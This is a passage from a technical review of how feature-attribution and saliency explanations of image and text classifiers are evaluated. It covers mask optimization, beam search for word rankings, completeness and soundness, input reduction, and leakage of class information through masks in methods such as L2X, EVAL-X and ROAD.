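where $\nabla x_u$ and $\nabla m_u$ are the changes in the image and in the mask at pixel $u$. In a uniform region such as the sky, the exponential factor is close to 1, and abrupt mask changes cost the full amount. At an edge in the image the factor is small, so the mask can follow the outline of an object. The penalty should work well against shapes drawn in the sky, but probably less well against swirls along the rim of a cup, where the image already has an edge.

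The optimizer and the tests again both use a blurred fill. Insertion was a partly independent check on I-GOS, which didn't optimize for it. iGOS++ includes insertion in its objective, so a high insertion score is weaker evidence that the mask shows what the model normally uses.

### Are artifacts mistakes or facts about the model?

The I-GOS group argues that networks are only guaranteed to work on images similar to their training data, so adversarial masks don't explain how a network behaves on natural images. Dabkowski and Gal similarly call them very poor explanations. Fong and Vedaldi consider artifacts informative because artifacts explain part of the network's behaviour, but try to suppress them to learn how the network behaves under normal conditions.

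These views are mostly compatible. The shapes in the sky show that GoogLeNet can fail while the pole is still visible, which matters to anyone worried about attacks, but they don't show that it used the sky to recognise the original photograph. The deletion score is the same whether we ask how GoogLeNet can fail or what it used, so we can't use the score to decide how to read the mask.

Not every surprising mask is an artifact. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi's mask highlighted a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. When they blurred boxes by hand, hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar. The training photographs for this class seem to contain more spoons than jars, so the network had probably learned a real but misleading association.

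iGOS++ led to a similar discovery in chest X-rays. A network trained on more than 10,000 images to detect COVID-19 sometimes relied on a printed character in the corner, and for some patients the character alone was enough for a positive result. Removing such characters from the data significantly improved how well classifiers generalised. This is much better evidence than a deletion score, because it comes from changing the data and training again. The fine resolution of the mask mattered too, since Grad-CAM's coarse map only pointed to the chest.

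Smooth masks suppress artifacts, but they assume that the evidence forms compact regions. Kolek and colleagues note that where it doesn't, the masks include nearby details that are irrelevant to the classifier. Wagner and colleagues used FGVis to find signs of diabetic eye disease in 89 retinal photographs. It detected the presence of small red dots, which cover only a few pixels, with a sensitivity of 86 percent. An earlier method based on coarse maps reached 50 percent under the same overlap rule.

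Kolek and colleagues try to avoid both problems. They define artifacts as edges that appear in the explanation but not in the original image. They mask the components of a shearlet transform, which describes an image by its edges and textures at different scales and directions, rather than pixels. They prove that masking these components cannot create new edges in an idealised continuous image. However, the theorem doesn't rule out removing small but critical parts of existing edges, and a mask that does this, for example by breaking the legs of a daddy longlegs, may also mislead.

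### Testing with a different operator

A mask that depends on artifacts of one fill should often stop working with another. Fong and Vedaldi checked this in their original paper. They smoothed masks that had been optimized with blur, turned them into simple on-off regions, and applied them to 5,000 images with constant, noise and blur fills. GoogLeNet's score fell quickly with all three. This suggests that the masks are in roughly the right place, but the smoothing would also have removed any fine artifacts. They also didn't compare these regions with random ones of the same size.

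Dabkowski and Gal evaluate masks without filling in removed pixels. They cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the highlighted region, enlarge it to the full input size, and run the classifier on it. The score is $\log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log(p)$, where $a$ is the rectangle's share of the image and $p$ is the probability of the class, so lower is better. Their masks scored 0.318, against 0.451 for plain gradients and 0.284 for boxes drawn by people around the objects. A faint pattern over the whole image would not improve this score, but the rectangle also includes everything around the highlighted pixels, so this is a weak test of fine detail.

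Later papers have mostly kept the same operator for the optimizer and the test. FGVis optimizes with a zero fill, and Wagner and colleagues compare its deletion score of 0.064 on ResNet50 with scores from the RISE paper, whose deletion test also uses zero. If they ran the same test, FGVis used a zero fill for both. Ra-NEM, the 2026 network from Møller and colleagues, also used the same operator for both.

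MaRC, the method in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, August 2025), is a partial exception. It combines the deletion and preservation games for both text and images, and encourages neighbouring features to have similar mask values. For text, MaRC and the test use the same removal operator, which replaces words with padding tokens, the filler that brings texts to the same length.

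On movie reviews, MaRC still scored lower on comprehensiveness than Shapley values, which also used padding tokens (0.518 against 0.728). MaRC has to produce connected passages, which limits its score. When Brinner and Zarrieß removed the term that encourages such passages, comprehensiveness rose to 0.535, but sufficiency worsened from 0.028 to 0.036. I-GOS showed the same pattern, with a much larger loss, when run without its penalty on abrupt changes.

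For images, the test averages results over white, black, mean-colour and blurred fills, so that a method that works with only one of them doesn't get a misleading score. On ResNet-101, MaRC optimized its masks with the first three, so only blur was new in the test. On a vision transformer, it used only blur, because the transformer often associated plain backgrounds with particular classes. The other three fills were new in that test, and MaRC still had the best sufficiency (0.139, against 0.146 for the next-best method), but it ranked only fifth of eleven on comprehensiveness.

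The sufficiency result suggests that the masks also work with fills other than the one used to find them, though the lead is small and the sample had only 500 images. The published scores pool all four fills, so they don't show how much worse MaRC did on the three new ones.

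## Do metric-optimized explanations hold up under other tests?

A search for a low deletion score can end with a mask that exploits the model, like the shapes in GoogLeNet's sky. Zhou and Shah nevertheless recommend searching for the explanation that maximizes a trusted metric. They consider the objections that the search may be so hard that it doesn't beat existing methods, and that the explanation it finds may fit only the metric's formula and the model's quirks. The second would be an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people optimize it.

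### Beam search over word rankings

Zhou and Shah maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, which is the same as the insertion score minus the deletion score:

$$\Delta = \text{Comp} - \text{Suff} = \frac{1}{d+1} \sum_{k=0}^{d} \left[ v(T_k) - v(N \setminus T_k) \right].$$

Only the order of the words matters, but a sentence of 19 words, the average in their data, has more than $10^{17}$ orders. Fortunately, each term of the sum depends only on which $k$ words come first, so one can score the beginning of a ranking before choosing the rest. Beam search works as follows:

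1. Try every word in first place. For each, compute the output without that word and the output with only that word.
2. Keep the $B$ best candidates, where $B$ is the beam size.
3. Extend each candidate with every word it doesn't yet contain, add the new term to its running total, and again keep the $B$ best.
4. Repeat until every word has a place, and return the ranking with the highest total.

In the earlier review with "great", "superb" and "cheap", either of the first two words is enough to keep the output high. A search for comprehensiveness alone with $B = 1$ puts "cheap" first and ends with the same poor ranking as occlusion. With $B = 2$, the search also keeps "great" as a candidate, finds that removing "superb" next lowers the output to 0.3, and reaches the best ranking. The combined objective finds this ranking even with $B = 1$. Its sufficiency part puts "great" first because keeping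 only "great" gives an output of 0.8, while keeping only "cheap" gives 0.3.

Zhou and Shah ran the search with $B = 100$ on RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned here to classify movie-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
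| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Beam search optimizes these scores directly, so its speed is more informative than its better scores. Even with $B = 1$, it reaches 0.697 in 0.38 seconds per sentence, while LIME takes 4.75 seconds. This answers the objection that the search is too hard, at least for short sentences.

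One can also use the optimum to scale other methods' scores, without treating it as an explanation. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) runs a beam search for the highest and lowest values that any ranking can reach on a given model and input, and rescales a method's score to its position between them. (AOPC is another name for comprehensiveness.) A raw score of 0.4 is excellent if the maximum is 0.45 but mediocre if it is 0.9, so comparing unscaled scores across models can mislead.

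### Zhou and Shah's checks for exploitation

If the search exploited details of its target metric, its rankings should do badly on related metrics. Zhou and Shah tested the rankings on four of these. Removing words in the order beam search ranked them flipped the predicted label after 25.2 percent were removed, compared with 28.1 percent for LIME, the next best method. On the two metrics where occlusion is guaranteed to score best, beam search also came behind LIME, slightly on decision flip rate (25.0 percent) and more clearly on deletion rank correlation (0.438).

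The fourth metric measures how steadily the output rises as words return from least to most important, and a random ranking did best on it. Zhou and Shah are right to reject this metric. A good ranking puts words that oppose the prediction at the bottom, so they return first and lower the output before it rises.

Zhou and Shah next checked whether the search exploits the model. For example, if removing "slightly" changes the output only after six particular words have gone, a search could rank "slightly" seventh to improve its score, but the gain would disappear if the order changed a little. They added random noise to each word's rank, with a standard deviation of up to four places. The beam-search rankings lost quality slightly faster than the others on some metrics, but they still did best on the comprehensiveness part of the target metric at the highest noise level, so they don't depend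 heavily on the exact order. However, a shuffled ranking still produces sentences with words missing, so a word that misleads RoBERTa in most such fragments would pass the check.

The third check doesn't rely on removal. Zhou and Shah gave the sentences random labels, planted text that reveals the label, and trained new models, which could succeed only by using the planted text. They then measured precision, the share of planted words among the equally many top-ranked words:

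| Planted evidence | Beam search | LIME | SHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word, both classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| A sentence, both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| A sentence, one class only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Word replacements, both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Word replacements, one class only | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

Beam search has a clear lead only when one class contains a planted sentence and the other doesn't. In that case, deleting the sentence produces a normal example of the other class, so the objective rewards exactly the right words. When both classes contain planted sentences, deleting one leaves a text with no planted sentence, which the model never saw in training. Even in the first case, beam search's lead of 0.92 to 0.84 depends on the measure. Finding every planted word means going through 38 percent of the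 beam-search ranking on average, but only 32 percent of LIME's.

Precision below 1 isn't always an error either. A model can classify "Such a beautiful work." from "beautiful" alone, and the measure would still penalise a ranking that leaves out the other three words.

Zhou and Shah also compared the attributions with people's ratings of how positive each word is. Beam search's attributions matched the ratings second best, after LIME's. This is reassuring if RoBERTa relies on the words that people find emotional, which is plausible for this dataset but is an assumption.

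All the removal metrics in the study delete words, as the search does. Zhou and Shah chose deletion because it is popular and left the choice of operator to other work. We therefore don't know whether their rankings would still score best if the test replaced words with a placeholder or with another model's suggestions. We can't tell from the planted text either, because that test uses different models and much more obvious cues.

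### Local search with a fixed budget

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) search for sets of words instead of rankings. For sufficiency, they look for the 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of words that best preserve the prediction. Their method, Parallel Local Search, runs ten searches, each starting from a random set of the required size. At each step, a search swaps a word in its set for one outside it, skips any set it has already tried, and keeps the change only if the score improves. Each search can evaluate the model up to 100 times.

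They compared it with standard attribution methods and with random search, which tries 1,000 random sets and keeps the best. The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points for BERT classifiers. SNLI consists of sentence pairs, while the other datasets pair a question or claim with a document of over 100 words.

| Dataset | Local search | Random search | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
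| SNLI | 88.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 | 34.0 |
| BoolQ | 72.8 | 55.8 | 52.0 | 16.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 56.3 | 42.8 | 47.6 | 26.5 |
| FEVER | 37.7 | 32.5 | 33.9 | 17.8 |
| MultiRC | 40.0 | 35.3 | 39.8 | 15.5 |

Local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. LIME did worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, so a good sufficiency score is apparently easy to get by trying many subsets. On SNLI, the subsets from random search made BERT more confident than the full text did.

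The budgets favoured the search methods, which could use 1,000 evaluations for each set size, while LIME used about 1,000 for one ranking that covered all four sizes. When Hase and colleagues divided 1,000 evaluations among the four sizes, search methods beat LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons and lost in 8, mostly on comprehensiveness for the longer texts.

On very short SST-2 sentences, where it was possible to check every set, local search found the best sufficiency score and came within 0.01 points of the best comprehensiveness score. Any problem with these explanations must therefore come from the objective rather than the search.

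In this study too, the searches and the scores use the same removal operator. It changes the attention mask to keep BERT from using the selected words. Hase and colleagues chose it after comparing how much accuracy a model lost when each of five operators removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words at random. Each operator removed the same words, so differences in accuracy should come from how the words were removed.

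The attention mask and BERT's placeholder for a missing word lowered accuracy the least. On SST-2, zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the placeholder did. Deleting words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on the same dataset by up to 4.72 points more than the attention mask did, in a setting close to that of Zhou and Shah's experiment. Averaging over a language model's suggestions often gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best operator, but this comparison is unfair because the other operators were tested with a majority vote over ten random removals per text and this one with a single removal.

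Hase and colleagues repeated their searches on models whose training included partly masked texts, and the scores often fell sharply. On BoolQ, random search's comprehensiveness dropped from 55.8 to 31.6, although the model's accuracy changed by less than half a point. They explain that subsets that push the model's confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find when the inputs are unfamiliar. A sizeable part of an optimized score may therefore reflect how the model reacts to unfamiliar inputs. But the retrained model may also use different evidence, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how much the search exploited those reactions. The paper also compares operators, but it doesn't test transfer, because sets found with one operator weren't scored with another.

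*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates an extreme case by adding a detector to a BERT classifier. The detector recognises whether an input is a full text, only the highlighted words, or the text without them. The classifier gives its normal output for full texts and whatever confidence maximises the score for the other two. On movie reviews, this raised comprehensiveness for randomly highlighted words from 0.01 to 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME on the original classifier. These scores can therefore change greatly while every normal prediction and explanation stays the same. The result isn't evidence that beam search exploits RoBERTa, because ordinary classifiers don't contain such a detector.

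### Completeness and soundness

The case for optimizing also depends on choosing the right metric. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens, and Zhou and Shah's rankings came first on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The choice of metric still needs justification, which Shanklin and colleagues argue depends on what the explanation claims and what it is for, such as telling a loan applicant why a bank refused them.

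*New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) adds a requirement that all three metrics lack: a method should not also produce high-scoring masks for labels the network rejects. In one example, a network gives a photograph of a bird a probability of at most 0.00001 for "frog", yet a mask optimized for "frog" had an insertion score of 0.71 for that label. A mask that preserves the label "bird" is less convincing if the same procedure can also do this for "frog". One reason this can happen is that the positions of the grey pixels carry information themselves.

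They borrow two terms from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can't prove false ones. Let $f_a$ be the network's probability for label $a$ on the full image. Let $\text{Ins}_a$ be the insertion score for that label, with a grey fill, when the ranking comes from a mask made for $a$. Leaving out small thresholds for labels with negligible probability, the definitions are

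$$\text{completeness}_a = \min\left(\frac{\text{Ins}_a}{f_a}, 1\right), \qquad \text{soundness}_a = \min\left(\frac{f_a}{\text{Ins}_a}, 1\right).$$

Completeness is low if the mask fails to recover the probability that the network gave the label. Soundness is low if the mask produces a much higher probability than the network gave. For each image, Gupta and colleagues take the worst value over all labels, then average over images.

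For example, a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". Strongly smoothed masks have insertion scores of 0.65 and 0.15 for these labels, so completeness is 0.97 and soundness is just under 0.9. Weakly smoothed masks have scores of 0.70 and 0.29. Their completeness is 1, but their soundness is less than 0.5 because the mask for "desktop computer" more than doubles the network's original probability for that label. The usual insertion test uses only the "desk" score, so it ranks the weakly smoothed mask higher.

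The same pattern appears on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Smoothing here is a penalty on abrupt changes in the mask. The masks in the first two rows are also coarse.

| Mask | Insertion | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong smoothing | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Weak smoothing | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Strong smoothing, full resolution | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

Earlier papers mostly justified smooth, coarse masks by saying that they avoid artifacts. Gupta and colleagues object that what looks like an artifact to us may matter to the network. Soundness gives a reason for smoothing that doesn't depend on appearance, because smoothing makes it harder to argue for a wrong label. They describe the loss of completeness as slight, but on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, going from no smoothing to the strongest setting lowered completeness from 0.80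 to 0.55 while raising soundness from 0.28 to 0.75.

A linear model shows why smoothing helps. Suppose 60 features each add 1 to the total and 40 each subtract 1, and the model predicts "positive" because the total is above zero. An unrestricted mask can keep only the 40 negative features, so that the model predicts "negative". But if the features are in random order and the mask must keep one unbroken run of them, a long run will contain roughly 60 percent positive features, so its total will almost certainly be positive too. Gupta and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the run must be longer when the model's original prediction is closer to a tie.

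A method can score well on soundness without making better masks. If it returns the top label's mask regardless of which label one asks about, it never produces a mask that supports a wrong label. When Gupta and colleagues tried this with their own method, soundness rose considerably and completeness didn't fall. They suggest also checking completeness on the less likely labels, where this trick does badly.

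Gupta and colleagues ran a rare test of optimized masks with a different operator. Their optimizer fills removed pixels with parts of random training images, while the insertion test uses grey. Using grey in the optimizer as well lowered the insertion score from 0.74 to 0.65 and completeness from 0.84 to 0.64. They think the random images help because the mask has to preserve the label despite competing content. Blücher and colleagues' Shapley values also transferred best when computed with patches from training images, so this operator may be a good choice for attribution more generally.

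The masks do poorly on deletion, however, scoring 0.50 against 0.45 for a random map (lower is better). The optimization did not target deletion, and Gupta and colleagues doubt that the deletion test is very informative on these images. The masks' insertion result also needs some caution, because a central blob drawn without using the network also scored 0.74, as the objects are usually in the centre. The blob's completeness was only 0.64.

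### When a few words or pixels are enough

A small set of features that preserves the prediction scores well on sufficiency but can look meaningless. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) studies this with input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the least important word as long as the prediction stays the same. In one example, a model uses a paragraph about Nikola Tesla to correctly answer the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction shortens the question to "did", the model gives the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

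Questions in this dataset shrank to 2.3 words on average. People's answer accuracy score was 81 with the full questions and 32 with the shortened ones. They had almost no preference between these shortened questions and questions shortened at random.

Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since the model was never trained to have low confidence on fragments. They then fine-tuned it to have low confidence on the reduced questions. Afterward, the average reduced question grew to 5 words, and the Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?". Accuracy on normal questions didn't fall, so the model evidently didn't need its confidence in "did" to answer them.

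Some odd results probably do reflect what a model uses. Another paragraph says where two football teams practised, and the question asks about the Broncos. Input reduction deletes "Broncos" first, and the model remains just as confident. The rest of the question is still intact, so the model was probably relying little on the team's name. Reduced inputs can also trigger the same predictions in other models. Feng and colleagues took 50 reduced SNLI examples from each of the three classes and gave them to a model with a different architecture, which made the same prediction as the original model 81.3 percent of the time. A model that always gave one answer would agree only a third of the time. The two models may have learned the same shortcut, since one sentence of an SNLI pair is often enough to guess the class.

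*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduced a similar idea, the sufficient input subset. This is a minimal set of features that keeps the model's confidence above a chosen threshold when all other features are missing. The subset is found by backward selection, which repeatedly removes the feature whose absence lowers that confidence least.

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) applied this to CIFAR-10, keeping 5 percent of each image's pixels (about 51) and filling the rest with the mean colour. A ResNet18 network classified 94.8 percent of these images correctly, compared with 95.2 percent of full images. Four people averaged 19.2 percent on the reduced images. When the 5 percent of pixels were chosen at random, the network's accuracy fell to chance level, 10 percent.

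Carter and colleagues argue that the surviving pixels are real patterns in the data. New networks trained only on such subsets reached 95.0 percent accuracy on the matching test subsets, against 51.3 percent for networks trained on random subsets. The subsets therefore contain information about the label, but some of it may not come from the photograph. Backward selection chooses pixels that support the first network's prediction, so their positions may encode that prediction. Because the first network is about 95 percent accurate, a new network that learned to infer its predictions from the pixel positions would be too.

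Other networks trained on full images classified only 26 to 29 percent of the ResNet18 subsets correctly. One was a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting point. Carter and colleagues infer that different networks rely on different patterns. The result could also mean that the subsets depend on how one particular network reacts to a nearly blank image. For one network, the pixels clustered along the bottom edge because of how the algorithm broke ties, so little can be inferred about the network from their location.

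Pixel subsets from ImageNet images are sometimes easier to interpret. For a panda, the remaining pixels included bamboo, and for a pizza, they followed the plate and the table. A network could well have learned these associations from its training photographs.

### Exploit, real cue or expected evidence?

A high score can therefore arise in three ways. The features may be artifacts of the removal operator, so that the prediction depends on fragments or blank areas that don't normally appear in the model's inputs. They may be a real cue that the model also uses on normal inputs, although people wouldn't expect it to. The bamboo may be such a cue, as was the spoon that Fong and Vedaldi found for "chocolate sauce". Or the features may be the evidence that a person would expect, such as the panda itself.

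Even an explanation that picks out expected evidence can be incomplete. Hase and colleagues discuss De Cao and colleagues' example of a model that decides whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s. A single 8 is enough to preserve the answer "more 8s", even though the model counts all the digits. Hase and colleagues reply that one should then change the objective instead of blaming the search. This is reasonable, but it means giving up the assumption that the best-scoring explanation is automatically the one we want.

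Showing the features to people identifies the expected evidence, but it can't separate an exploit from an unintuitive cue, because both look wrong. For that, one has to keep the explanation and the model fixed and change the operator. If a mask optimized with grey works only with grey and similar fills, it is probably an exploit. One should also compare it with random masks of the same size and shape. The most direct test avoids artificial fills altogether by changing the suspected cue in otherwise normal inputs, for example by photographing chocolate sauce with and without a spoon:

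| What the explanation found | Very different operator | Cue changed in normal inputs | People see only the highlighted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit of the operator | Effect mostly disappears | Little change in output | Usually can't tell the class |
| Real but unintuitive cue | Effect remains | Output changes | Often can't tell the class |
| Expected evidence | Effect remains | Output changes | Can usually tell the class |

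## Can a mask score well without showing the evidence the model used?

A mask can score well without showing the evidence the model used, because the choice of which features to keep can itself reveal the class. Suppose every image belongs to class 0 or class 1, and a selector (the part of an explanation method that decides what to keep) keeps one pixel and paints the rest grey. It keeps the left pixel for class 0 and the right pixel for class 1, whatever their colours. Anyone who knows this rule can tell the class from the position of the remaining pixel. But that pixel's colour may have nothing to do with the class, and the features the selector used to work out the class are all painted grey.

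*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that L2X, a published method, behaves this way. L2X trains two networks together, a selector and a predictor that names the class from the selected features. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 pixels each, L2X kept one pixel per image and its predictor was still right 96.0 percent of the time, compared with 97.8 percent for a network that used whole images. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, so the predictor had probably learned which digit each position stands for.

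The training objective also favours this. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best solution keeps at most one feature when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective penalises every extra feature. The selector classifies the input itself and signals the class by which feature, if any, it keeps.

### Which model scores the masked input?

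A code like this only works if the model that scores the masked input responds to it. There are three common choices:

- The original model, left unchanged, as in most deletion and insertion tests. It has never learned the code. A selector can only use patterns that the model already reacts to, and searching for those can produce adversarial masks.
- A model trained on the method's own masks. L2X's predictor is one example. Another is ROAR (remove and retrain), a test from 2019 that removes the top-ranked features throughout the dataset and trains a new model on what remains. Training makes the masked inputs familiar, but it also lets the new model learn the code.
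- A model trained on random masks. EVAL-X, the test that Jethani and colleagues propose, keeps each feature with probability one half during training, regardless of the image. The positions then say nothing about the class, so the model has to learn from the values.

On MNIST, EVAL-X gave very different results from the methods' own predictors. INVASE, like L2X, trains its selector and predictor together.

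| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X drops almost to chance. REAL-X, which the same paper introduces, does much better, but its selector trains against a predictor that learns from random masks, just as EVAL-X does. The method therefore matches the test, though not through its fill. Better evidence for REAL-X comes from two radiologists who ranked the explanations of four methods on 50 chest X-rays and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08.

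EVAL-X can also receive unfamiliar inputs. Its random training masks keep about 392 of the 784 pixels and almost never fewer than 300, so an image with only one pixel left is unlike anything it was trained on. This hardly matters for L2X, since no model could recognise a digit from one pixel's brightness, but it could unfairly lower the scores of other small selections.

A newly trained model also differs from the one we wanted to explain. If we train it on the dataset's labels, its accuracy shows whether the kept features predict the label, but the original model may use other features to predict it. To study the original model, we would have to train the new one to reproduce the original's outputs.

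### Separating the mask from the pixels

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse leakage with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after filling. Then

$$I(x'; C) = \underbrace{I(C; x' \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C; M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C; M \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}.$$

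The left side limits the accuracy a retrained model can reach. The first term on the right is the information the filled image adds once we know the mask, and the second is the information in the mask alone. The mitigator is the information the mask would still add once we have seen the filled image, and it is large when the fill hides the mask.

In the example with the left and right pixels, suppose the classes are equally common and each pixel is black or white at random. The mask reveals the class, which is 1 bit of information. With a grey fill, anyone can see which pixel was kept, so the mitigator is 0 and the total is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the fill is randomly black or white, nobody can tell which pixel is original, so the mitigator is 1 bit and the total is $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$.

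A small first term, "feature information", doesn't prove that the kept features are uninformative, because the formula attributes any class information they share with the mask to the mask. If the mask already determines the class, this term is zero even when the kept pixels show the whole object.

Leakage can also lower a good method's score. Rong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map finds the object, so removing the most influential pixels first leaves a hole where the object was. A retrained model can infer the answer from the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the map appears to have failed.

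Masks alone can reveal much of the class information in real images. A network trained on CIFAR-10 masks from eight gradient-based attribution methods, without any pixel values, reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for full images. These methods had not been trained to encode the class in the mask, but a mask that follows the outline of a bird may be enough to recognise a bird. Filling the removed pixels with the mean colour, the usual choice, did little to hide the masks, since a small network could identify the filled pixels almost without error.

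### A fill that is harder to detect

Rong and colleagues therefore estimate each missing pixel from its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. They solve for adjacent missing pixels together, then add a little noise so that a network can't detect the exact averages. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), uses this fill with the original model.

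They ranked the eight methods under different versions of the test and measured the agreement between rankings by Spearman correlation:

| Rankings compared | Mean-colour fill | Neighbour fill |
|---|---|---|
| Two removal orders, retrained models | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Two removal orders, original model | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retrained against original, most influential first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained against original, least influential first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

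Leakage is a natural explanation for the first row. A mask that reveals the class keeps a retrained model's accuracy high in both removal orders. High accuracy counts against the method when the most influential pixels are removed first, and in its favour when the least influential are removed first. Integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image, the method whose masks alone gave almost 80 percent accuracy, fits this pattern. With the mean-colour fill, it ranked last of four versions of integrated gradients when the most influential pixels were removed first, and first when the least influential were. With the neighbour fill, it ranked first in both orders.

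But leakage can't fully explain the rise in agreement, because agreement rose almost as much with the original model, which could not have learned from the masks. The neighbour fill probably also helps by making the images less unusual. The last two rows are consistent with this, and led Rong and colleagues to conclude that retraining is unnecessary with this fill. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from about 78 minutes to 33 seconds.

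Some disagreement remains, and they don't think perfect agreement is necessarily desirable, because one method may be particularly good at finding irrelevant pixels. A similar fill did not produce strong agreement in Duan and colleagues' larger benchmark.

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues object to changing the fill at all, because most attribution methods measure contributions relative to some baseline. A fill chosen to prevent leakage can differ from that baseline.

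They also identify a problem in ROAR unrelated to the mask's shape. When ROAR removes the highest scores first, features with negative scores stay in the image. A feature can score negatively because it supports another class even more strongly than the right one, and still help a new model recognise the right class. Accuracy then stays high even though the map was correct. Cai and colleagues prefer to train on only the top-ranked features, but this alone doesn't stop a new model from learning the mask's shape.

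### When does a selection encode the answer?

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem without reference to any particular fill. An explanation encodes if, once we know the values of the selected features, learning that the method selected them still changes the probability of the label:

$$p(y \mid \text{values}, \text{selection}) \neq p(y \mid \text{values}).$$

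If the left pixel is black, the two classes are equally likely. Also knowing that the selector chose that pixel makes class 0 certain, so the selector's choice encodes the class. A selector that always keeps the left pixel doesn't encode the class, because its choice never varies.

Encoding can be much less obvious than this. In another of their examples, the input is three random bits $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c = 1$, the label copies $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c = 0$, it copies $b$ with probability 0.9. One selector shows only the bit that the label copies. That bit is relevant, but its value alone predicts the label with only 70 percent accuracy. Adding its position raises the accuracy to 90 percent, because the position reveals $c$, which the explanation leaves out.

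An ideal EVAL-X model gives the following scores. Each is the average logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true label, so closer to zero is better.

| Selector keeps | Encodes? | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ and the copied bit | No | −0.33 |
| Only the copied bit | Yes | −0.44 |
| Always $a$ | No | −0.61 |
| Always $c$ | No | −0.69 |

Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, as in the first row. But if the selector may keep only one bit, the encoding selector scores highest. ROAR is even less reliable, giving the encoding selector a perfect score because, without the copied bit, the other two bits carry no information about the label.

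Training on random masks doesn't always prevent encoding. In one test, each image contained two animal pictures and a colour patch that determined which picture set the label. REAL-X could keep only one patch, and it always kept the picture that set the label, so it never showed the colour.

Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score. With a large enough penalty, any explanation that doesn't encode beats any that does. It therefore ranks "always $c$" above "only the copied bit", although $c$ alone predicts nothing. Whether that ranking is right depends on how much harm hiding $c$ would do.

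A mask that leaves out evidence the model used could do harm in medicine. Jethani and colleagues describe a model that predicts the risk of death for patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is informative. Otherwise, a chest X-ray may be. An explanation that shows only the relevant image leaves out the blood test that made it relevant.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) studies such switch features when the fill is a fixed value. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the selector replaces it with zero whenever it is positive. The predictor can learn that zero means "positive". The selector then omits the switch half the time with no loss of accuracy. On synthetic data with a known switch, INVASE identified it as important in about 51 percent of cases and L2X in about 58 percent. REAL-X, which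 was free to choose how many features to keep in this experiment, identified it in all cases.

Hide&Seek, the method they introduce, did too. It still trains the selector and predictor together, but it replaces removed features with random draws from each feature's distribution, so no single value can serve as a signal. They say leakage is impossible if the draws also depend on the selected features, but in practice Hide&Seek's draws don't. Even so, it identified the switch more than 99 percent of the time when the features were strongly correlated.

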